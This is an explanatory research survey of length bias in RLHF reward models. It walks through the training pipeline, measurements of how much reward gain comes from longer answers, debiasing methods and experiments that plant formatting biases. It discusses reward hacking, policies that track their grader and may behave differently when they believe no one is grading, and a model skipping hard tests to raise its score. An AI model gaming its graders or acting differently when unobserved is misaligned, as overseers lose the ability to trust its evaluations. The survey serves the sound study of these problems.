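# Length Bias in RLHF Reward Models as Evidence About Whether Policies Model Their Evaluators

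## RLHF, length bias and three explanations of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Developers often use it after pretraining, when the model does not yet reliably follow instructions, to shape how chat assistants behave. A well-known side effect is that models tend to give longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that in some settings most of the measured gain in reward comes from this added length.

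Many researchers treat length bias as a fault to repair in the scoring. It is also evidence, of uncertain weight, about what the trained model has learned. The model may simply have acquired a habit of writing more, or it may have learned something about the person or system that scores its answers, and write at length because it predicts that long answers will score well. Both possibilities produce the same behaviour as long as the scorer favours long answers. If the scoring changes or stops, a habit continues, but a model that tracks its scorer may behave quite differently once it predicts that its answers won't be scored. Its good conduct in tests would then be weak evidence of its conduct elsewhere.

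### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer, so the policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual three-stage pipeline.

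The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 training prompts.

Next comes the reward model, which stands in for the human raters. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and labellers say which they prefer. Such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model itself is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly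 use the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives any answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, i.e. it minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

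The data for this stage show which answer a labeller chose, but not why. One labeller may pick the longer answer because it covers more, another because it looks more thorough, and both leave the same record. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, so a feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that is related to it.

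In the last stage the policy learns from the reward model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model returns one score for the whole of it. An algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

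where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over prompts and over the answers that the policy writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from the supervised stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's; it is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

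Rafailov and colleagues explain that that penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. According to *Back to Basics* (2024), optimising without the penalty makes the model's writing less coherent.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how a small error in the scores can become a large shift in behaviour. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 points higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy then writes the longer answer $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often as the shorter one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the policy in the same direction.

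In production, developers usually run the pipeline more than once and keep updating the preference data and reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes RLHF as an ongoing process.

A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its loss function is derived from the same KL-penalised objective.

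### Length bias

A grader here is anything that scores the policy's output: a human rater, a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or a test program. Length bias is a grader's tendency to score longer answers higher than their content warrants.

Suppose someone asks how many days there are in a leap year. One answer is "A leap year has 366 days; the extra one is 29 February." Another is "Great question! A leap year is a special kind of year that has one more day than an ordinary year. An ordinary year has 365 days, which means that a leap year has 366. The extra day comes at the end of February, so that February has 29 days. In short, a leap year has 366 days." Both are correct, but the second uses nearly five times as many words and adds almost nothing that the person asked for. A reward model that scores the second answer clearly higher has a length bias, at least on this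 pair.

Length is often a by-product of useful content. If the person had asked why leap years exist, twelve words would probably not have been enough, and a grader would have been right to prefer a fuller answer. Singhal and colleagues accordingly allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise where it brings more information. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses the usual shorthand, that a biased grader favours longer responses regardless of quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use a more careful standard in *One Bias After Another*. When correctness is the same, length alone should make no difference to the reward, so that wordiness never leads the model to prefer a wrong answer. In the leap-year case, a reward model should pick either correct answer over "365 days" equally reliably. This standard also covers the opposite error,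 in which a grader marks a correct answer down for being wordy.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature of an answer spurious if average true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other measured features are fixed. Otherwise, the feature is relevant. Length tends to fall between the two, since longer answers in ordinary data are often also more complete, and that correlation can be enough to make length relevant under this definition. Measuring length bias therefore requires holding content fixed, and much of the disagreement over particular measurements is about how well they do this.

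Length bias in a grader is distinct from wordiness in a policy. A biased reward model need not produce a wordy policy, for example if the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is so high that training hardly changes the policy. A policy can also be wordy because the contractors who wrote its demonstrations were wordy.

### Three explanations of a policy that writes more

Suppose, then, that a policy has trained against a reward model with a length bias and now writes longer answers. What has it learned?

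The explanation that assumes the least is that the policy has a fixed length habit, meaning it has learned to write more regardless of who grades its output or what they reward. This habit could be as simple as a lower probability of stopping at the end of each paragraph. A standard example from outside language is an agent trained on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent collected coins throughout training, but it had learned only to run to the right.

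A cue-dependent habit is more selective. The policy writes more when the prompt has certain features, without any belief about a grader. It might expand on any prompt that contains "explain" or "why", and stay brief when the prompt asks for a number. If a reward model scores longer answers higher for advice but not for arithmetic, the policy can learn to reproduce that pattern in detail, and an observer might easily mistake the habit for knowledge of the reward model. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues for this general picture of reinforcement learning. In his view, rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens the routines that recognise rubbish, seek it and put it away, but does not normally make the reward itself the agent's goal.

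In grader-tracking, the policy represents what its grader rewards and acts on that belief, so its behaviour changes when the belief changes. It writes 57 words about leap years because it believes the grader wants 57 words. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), and they treat it as a matter of degree. Their definition applies whether the policy seeks approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. It also covers policies that act on a belief about their grader without putting it into words.

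Theorists disagree about whether reinforcement selects for one of these over the others. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) compare the view that capable systems will learn to pursue reward with the view that reward only instills context-dependent patterns in them, and observe that both kinds of system would do well in training. A related post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, calls a policy a "kludge" if it pursues various proxies for reward, such as flattering the user. A habit of writing at length fits that description well.

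More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and different ones can apply in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rough heuristics about user satisfaction in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders in agentic tasks, which involve many steps and tools, if those tasks resemble its training environments. They therefore define reward-seeking relative to a specified set of inputs. A finding about length in chat answers is not enough to establish how the same model approaches a programming test.

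### Exploiting a grader and representing one

Discussions of length bias often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that training exploited the grader, meaning that the policy's scores rose through a feature the grader overvalued. A researcher can establish this by comparing the quality of answers with their rewards, without examining the policy. The second is that the policy represents the grader, which requires evidence about what the policy's behaviour depends on.

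A policy can exploit a flaw in its reward without representing the process that scores it. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. They do not count this as reward-seeking, because it requires no awareness of a scoring process. Their blog post on the same research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example closer to language models, in which a model always marks difficult software tests as ones to skip. This raises its score on programming tasks, but it may be only a narrow rule that happened to be rewarded.

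A policy can also represent its grader without exploiting it. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a policy that tracks the grader has nothing to exploit and produces good answers. Its behavior would reveal this tracking only when what the grader rewards differed from what the developers want. So proof that a policy gained its reward by writing more shows that it exploited the grader, but is compatible with all three explanations.

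### What each explanation predicts

Telling the explanations apart requires changing the grading and measuring the length of the answers. The table lists three such changes, with the prompts held fixed.

| Explanation | (a) The grader changes, without retraining | (b) The model learns that its grader now prefers short answers | (c) The model believes that no one is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length habit | Answers stay long | Answers stay long | Answers stay long |
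| Cue-dependent habit | Answers stay long wherever the cues are present | No change, unless the news itself acts as a cue | No change, unless the sign that no one is grading acts as a cue |
| Grader-tracking | No change until the model notices; then length follows what it believes the new grader rewards | Answers become shorter | Length no longer has expected reward to support it; it may change, in a direction that the explanation leaves open |

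Replacing the grader, as in (a), is the easiest of these changes to make and the least informative. Under all three explanations, a policy that receives no sign of the replacement should not change its answers. If its answers do change, the cause is probably a change in the prompts, since a new evaluation usually has its own questions and formatting.

Case (b) separates the explanations best, but much depends on how the model learns that the grader prefers short answers. If the prompt says so, a model that takes no account of graders could still treat the statement as an instruction to be brief, so the model has to learn it some other way. Even then, the model might infer that users also prefer short answers, and shorten its answers for their sake. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and they address it by giving the model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the user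 prefer, so that it cannot please both. A failure to shorten is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have believed what it learned, or may not have recalled it while answering.

For (c), grader-tracking predicts that the policy's answers will no longer be tied to a grader's approval, but not how the policy will answer instead. Højmark and colleagues describe the approval that the policy was tracking as undefined when no grader is present. The policy might become terse, or fall back on whatever it thinks the user wants. It might also keep writing at length out of habit, since training that rewarded long answers could leave it with both the habit and a belief about what the grader prefers.

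## How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's reward gain in RLHF comes from writing longer answers. They trained Llama-7B, an open language model, on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains mostly technical answers from the Stack Exchange forums and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, and an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, made one of them worse.

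For each of the three datasets, the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy against it. On held-out prompts, they sampled 500 answers from this policy and 500 from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from. Answers became longer on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Comparing answers of similar length

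Average reward can rise because the policy writes better-scoring answers at a given length, or because it moves to lengths that score higher. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted all the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the average reward of the SFT model's answers from that of the PPO policy's answers. The weighted average of these differences is the non-length reward gain (NRG):

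$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in that bucket from both models together, and $N$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose the SFT model and the PPO policy each write 100 answers, which we sort into a short bucket and a long one. The SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1.0. The PPO policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But the gain within each bucket is only 0.1, so the NRG is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the PPO policy writing 60 more long answers and 60 fewer short ones, since long answers earn 1.0 more reward on average.

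The table below shows the results for standard PPO. Only the shares are comparable between rows, because each dataset's reward model has its own scale.

| Dataset | Average length, before and after PPO | Total reward gain | NRG | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |

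On WebGPT, almost the whole gain disappears when answers of similar length are compared. On Stack, much more of it remains, but this may be partly an artefact of the length limit. Singhal and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, so an average of 257 means nearly every answer ran to the limit. The SFT model was already close to it, which left PPO little room to raise the reward through length. They suggest this as the likely reason more of the gain remains on Stack, and add that technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

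### From the preference labels to the reward model

The datasets lean only slightly towards long answers. Singhal and colleagues checked how often always picking the longer answer would match the labels, and compared this with how strongly the trained reward model's scores correlate with length. For the second measure, they sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the Pearson correlation between length and reward, and averaged over prompts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line.

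| Dataset | Longer answer is the preferred one | Reward model agrees with the label | Correlation of reward with length, within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Correlations can be converted to percentages for comparison with the labels if lengths and rewards roughly follow bell curves. WebGPT's correlation of 0.72 then means that the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD. The comparison is rough because these figures concern a model's own samples rather than the pairs in the dataset, but in every case the reward model favours length more than the labels do. The gap is widest on WebGPT, where the labels favour length least. The imbalance in the labels therefore can't fully explain the reward model's bias.

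To see how the dependence on length arises, Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five passes through the data. For each pair of answers, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over all passes but the first. A large positive average means that the reward model confidently ranks the pair as labeled, and a large negative one means that it confidently reverses the ranking. Most pairs had averages near zero, which means that the reward model hardly learned to tell the two answers apart.

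They then grouped the pairs by this number and counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one. That share rose steadily with the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer, from less than half of the pairs it got confidently wrong to more than half of those it got confidently right. The pattern was clearest in WebGPT, the dataset where the smallest share of the reward gain came from something other than length.

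Their explanation is that the reward model can't find a clear pattern in most preference data, so a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, has a disproportionate effect. This is plausible, since a weak signal that always points the same way can add up over training while signals specific to single pairs cancel out. But any reward model that scored by length would produce the same plot, whatever the reason, so the plot is good evidence that the confident predictions follow length but weaker evidence that the easy pairs are the cause. A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, so size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

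*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similar bias on other data. It scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that rewards rose strongly with length. The bias depends on what the preferences are about. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness alone, for which a short refusal is often enough, its within-prompt correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. This suggests that the growth in the other settings came from the reward models and not from a general tendency of PPO to lengthen text.

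### Thin buckets and useful length

The bucket method is weak on WebGPT, where its result is most striking, because it can only compare the two models in buckets that contain answers from both. SFT answers there average 100 tokens and PPO answers 230, so few buckets do. The 2.0% figure is therefore based on the SFT model's unusually long answers and the PPO policy's unusually short ones. These may also be answers to different kinds of question, since an SFT model probably writes 200 tokens mainly when a question calls for it, whereas the PPO policy writes that much for almost anything.

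Because the overlap was thin, Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as high, which keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. On WebGPT the policy then averaged 120 tokens, and the share of the gain not due to length rose from 2% to 15.1%. This was mainly because the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20, while the NRG rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. With the higher penalty, the share was 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack. The 2% figure is fragile, but about 85% of the WebGPT gain still came with length when the two models' answers were of similar length.

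A more basic objection is that the extra length may make the answers better. The published samples from WebGPT include examples for and against this. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gives one sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO policy gives seven that move from muscle control to sleeping posture to medication and conclude that it is mostly a matter of comfort. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the SFT model wrongly picks paper and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly picks iron and aluminium nails and goes through the other options, though its account of the physics is muddled. A bucket comparison would attribute the higher reward for either long answer to length if other answers of that length scored equally well.

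Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers can be useful, but they worry that PPO improved so little else and that the reward models seem to have learned length at the expense of other features. The accuracy figures support this concern, at least on WebGPT, where a full reward model agrees with the labels only six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer. They also found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of PPO's improvement in simulated preference evaluations. These results are good evidence that the reward models learned little besides length, but they don't show that the length was useless to readers.

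Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) with two common corrections for length bias: balancing the training pairs by length and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. So a correlation of zero isn't necessarily the right target.

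In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of content by experiment. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer, changing only its length. GPT-4o also changes other things, such as typos, so they had it rewrite the new version back toward the original length and compared the two rewritten versions. Changes that GPT-4o makes in both directions then cancel out on average. The method assumes that these side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward independently of length.

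As a check, Reber and colleagues used a film-review classifier as the grader, which should score only how positive a review is. When they chose a sample in which long reviews were more often positive, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a large effect of length, while double rewriting kept the estimate near zero. They also applied both methods to several leading reward models, and double rewriting again gave much smaller estimates. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons.

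This result doesn't carry over directly to Singhal and colleagues' reward models, which were weaker and which Reber and colleagues did not test. Rewriting is also hard to interpret, because a rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer, and whether the addition counts as content is a matter of judgement. But the experiment does affect how to read the NRG, because the bucket method attributes to length everything that tends to come with it, including extra facts and worked explanations. The 98% on WebGPT is the share of the gain that came with longer answers, and some unknown part of that share would have come from what those answers contained.

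### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The best open reward models no longer show the strong correlations between reward and length found in 2023. Fein and colleagues tested four recent models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They sampled 64 answers to each of 512 everyday prompts and computed the correlation between reward and length within each prompt. It averaged 0.17 for the DeBERTa model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the others. Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 using the same kind of statistic, but with different prompts and a different model writing the answers. These differences must explain part of the drop, because the DeBERTa model also scores low here despite its severe length bias on other tests.

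One such test uses school mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. Each reward model had to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one, both usually under 200 words. The DeBERTa model scored 50%, no better than chance, but its accuracy rose to 84% when the correct answer was padded to an average of 477 words. The same padding lowered the newer models' accuracy, from 81% to 56% for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and from 85% to 71% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for wordy answers.

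The penalty seems to apply mainly to heavy padding. Among ordinary sampled answers to the same kind of problem, the correlations between the four newer models' scores and answer length were all between −0.03 and 0.03. On such problems, a policy trained against one of these models would gain little by making its answers modestly longer or shorter.

Newer base models don't remove length bias by themselves. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models, with no length correction, on Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B as base models, both much more recent than Llama-7B. Each reward model agreed with the human about 81% of the time when the human had preferred the longer answer. When the human had preferred the shorter one, agreement fell to 57% for the Qwen model and 48% for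 the Gemma model. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs, which implies that the Qwen model picked the longer answer in roughly 65% of pairs and the Gemma model in roughly 69%. The data and how developers filter them probably matter more here than the age of the base model.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve to reward as a function of length. Reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly. Doubling the length of its answers would therefore raise reward considerably for a policy that writes 40 tokens, but hardly at all for one that writes 150. A single correlation averages over this difference, and a penalty proportional to length would over-correct long answers. Singhal and colleagues' buckets avoid this problem because they don't depend on a linear relationship.

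Some recent figures look higher because they pool answers to different prompts. For Fein and colleagues' five reward models, pooled correlations between length and reward ranged from 0.27 to 0.61 on a standard benchmark. *PIKA* (2025), a project on synthetic training data, found 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. Pooling mixes a preference for length with differences between prompts, some of which may get both longer answers and higher scores. A policy can't choose its prompts, so the correlation within a prompt is closer to what it can exploit. In *PIKA*, the reward model scored the longest of the five answers highest for 30.8% of prompts. The paper cites this as a sign that length isn't the dominant factor, which seems right, though chance would give only 20%.

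Length also still matters in reward-model training. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that reduces bias by giving some training pairs more weight than others. Of the surface features compared, length correlated most strongly with these weights (−0.23), so pairs with a longer preferred answer tended to get less weight.

Some developers now replace the preference-trained reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Rubrics can also reward length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on criteria for what an answer should include, and longer answers met more of these. Criteria for what an answer should leave out showed no such relationship with length. Whether this is a bias depends on whether readers want everything on the list.

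The 2023 findings thus still fit reward models trained conventionally on older comparisons, but not those trained on carefully curated ones, which score longer responses to the same prompt only slightly higher and sometimes lower. All of these measurements come from open reward models, and developers of commercial assistants rarely publish theirs. Because the measurements cover only reward models, finding out how much of a current policy's gain comes with length would require training a policy against one of the newer reward models and repeating the bucket comparison.

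### Where the reward came from and how the policy produces length

The NRG depends only on the answers and their scores. Two policies that write the same answers therefore have the same NRG, even if one has a fixed tendency to write long answers and the other represents its grader. A low NRG is evidence that training exploited the grader, but not that the policy represents it.

In the WebGPT run, Singhal and colleagues cut answers off at 156 tokens during training but allowed 256 in the evaluation. The policy then averaged 230 tokens, well beyond any length at which it had ever received a reward. The simplest explanation is that PPO had made the policy less likely to stop, a crude, fixed habit that kept it writing under the higher limit. But a policy that had learned that its grader scores long answers higher could produce the same average.

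## Training experiments that reward length alone or take it away

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of a policy's improvement the length reward caused, which a correlation between reward and length can't show. They trained policies with a reward that measured only length, and then tried to remove length from the ordinary reward.

### Length as the only reward

For the first experiment they kept PPO and the KL penalty but replaced the reward model with a formula:

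$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target length. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens earns 1, and one that is 50% shorter or longer earns 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the SFT model's average. The reward depends only on length, so an off-topic answer earns as much as a relevant one with the same number of tokens. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from writing nonsense of the target length.

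For comparison, they also ran the same training without the KL penalty and, in a test with no training, sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. They judged the results with AlpacaFarm, in which 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models choose between two answers. The table gives each method's win rate over the SFT model on 500 held-out prompts, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

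| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula comes within two percentage points of the learned reward model on every dataset. With 500 comparisons, sampling error is about two points, so the two are indistinguishable. The reward models had learned from tens of thousands of preference pairs, but these annotators could detect no advantage in policies trained on them over policies trained on a token count.

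On WebGPT, training on length must have changed something besides length. The policy trained on the length formula averages only 118 tokens, about half as many as standard PPO, and wins nearly as often. The longest of eight SFT answers average 141 tokens but win only 48% of the time. If the annotators were judging by length alone, the longer answers should have done better. On Stack, a preference for long answers could fully explain the result, since picking the longest of eight answers wins 57% of the time.

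Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or rambling text is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a large penalty. The policy may therefore incur the smallest penalty for reaching the target length by writing a more descriptive answer of a kind the SFT model already produces sometimes. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers became longer but won less often. On Stack, removing the penalty made almost no difference.

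The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Sampling eight answers and keeping the longest may select the ones that went off topic, whereas training shifts the whole distribution. The formula also penalises answers far above or far below the target, so the trained policy may have gained mainly by giving fewer one-line replies, and we can't tell from average lengths whether it did.

In any of these cases, a policy became better at answering questions, by the annotators' standards, although its reward contained no information about good answers. An improvement in content during RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned what its grader values in content. However, the experiment doesn't show that standard PPO produces an equally simple policy. The two WebGPT policies differ by 112 tokens per answer, and policies with similar win rates can behave differently.

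### Removing length from the reward

If length drives the gains, a developer might hope to stop the policy from gaining reward through length so that it improves in other ways. Singhal and colleagues tried this during PPO by tripling the KL penalty coefficient, rescaling the rewards using a moving average of their mean and spread, subtracting a length penalty, or leaving overlong answers out of the updates. They also tried changing the preference data before training the reward model.

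The next table gives win rates against standard PPO, so 50% means no difference. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, for comparison | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
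| Long answers left out | 48% (127) | failed | failed |
| Preference data balanced by length | no result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Mismatched pairs added to the data | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |

None of the changes to PPO brought answers back to the SFT model's length, and all of them lowered the final reward. But on WebGPT, quality fell only slightly. The policy trained with rescaled rewards averaged 128 tokens, and annotators preferred it to the standard PPO policy, which averaged 230, in 49% of comparisons. The hundred or so extra tokens from standard PPO seem to have raised the reward model's score but done little to improve the answers.

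To remove the length bias from the training data, Singhal and colleagues grouped the preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until a longer answer was as likely to be rejected as preferred. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model then agreed with the labels only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the labels no longer favoured length.

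Stack is the exception. Balancing lowered the correlation from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting reward model had 61.9% accuracy. The policy trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. As in the harmlessness experiment, PPO did not lengthen answers when reward did not rise with length.

Part of the win may come from annotators rewarding complete answers as much as better ones. Standard PPO's answers on Stack nearly all ran to the 256-token limit, and published examples break off mid-sentence. A policy that writes 148 tokens can usually finish its answer.

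The last row of the table describes a different fix, in which Singhal and colleagues added pairs that rank a rejected answer to the prompt above an answer to an unrelated prompt. These pairs train the reward model to score relevant answers higher. Adding them was the only change that reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but answers still grew longer.

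Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, proposed to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model has two output layers, or heads, that share everything below them. During training the sum of the two scores has to predict the labeller's choice, and an additional loss pushes the heads apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r^L, \mathrm{len})$$

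Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch, $r^Q$ is the quality head's score and $r^L$ is the length head's score. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length head's score correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's score doesn't correlate with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. The length head thus captures the part of the labels that length explains, and the developers discard that head before reinforcement learning begins.

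On the OpenAssistant dataset of human-rated conversations, Kendall's rank correlation between answer length and score fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01 for the quality head, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The quality head still agreed with the labellers far more often when they preferred the longer answer (82.4% of pairs) than when they preferred the shorter one (45.4%). The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. Features that tend to accompany length, such as detail, could account for much of the remaining gap.

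Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average length, and compared the best score each method reached at a given length. From about 210 tokens upwards, policies trained on the quality head did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. Eight college students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred the quality-head policies' answers. A length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token, so it can remove only a linear dependence on length, which Chen and colleagues think is why it worked less well.

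### Planting a bias

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse experiment in *From Lists to Emojis*. They put a bias toward bold text and bulleted lists into the reward to see whether the policy would pick it up. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, and deleted every pair that contained these formats. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were the same except that the preferred one had the formatting.

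A reward model trained without the added pairs preferred the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, the reward model preferred the list 77.5% of the time. For bold text, the same share of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset had about 72,000 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against such reward models, and the policies used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger with PPO and with iterative DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes new answers for the reward model to rank, than with a single round of DPO. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO was about as biased as single-round DPO after 60,000, and further rounds increased the bias. Most of these runs used a reward model trained on a larger share of biased pairs,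 0.7% for bold and 1.4% for lists, though some iterative runs kept the share below 1%.

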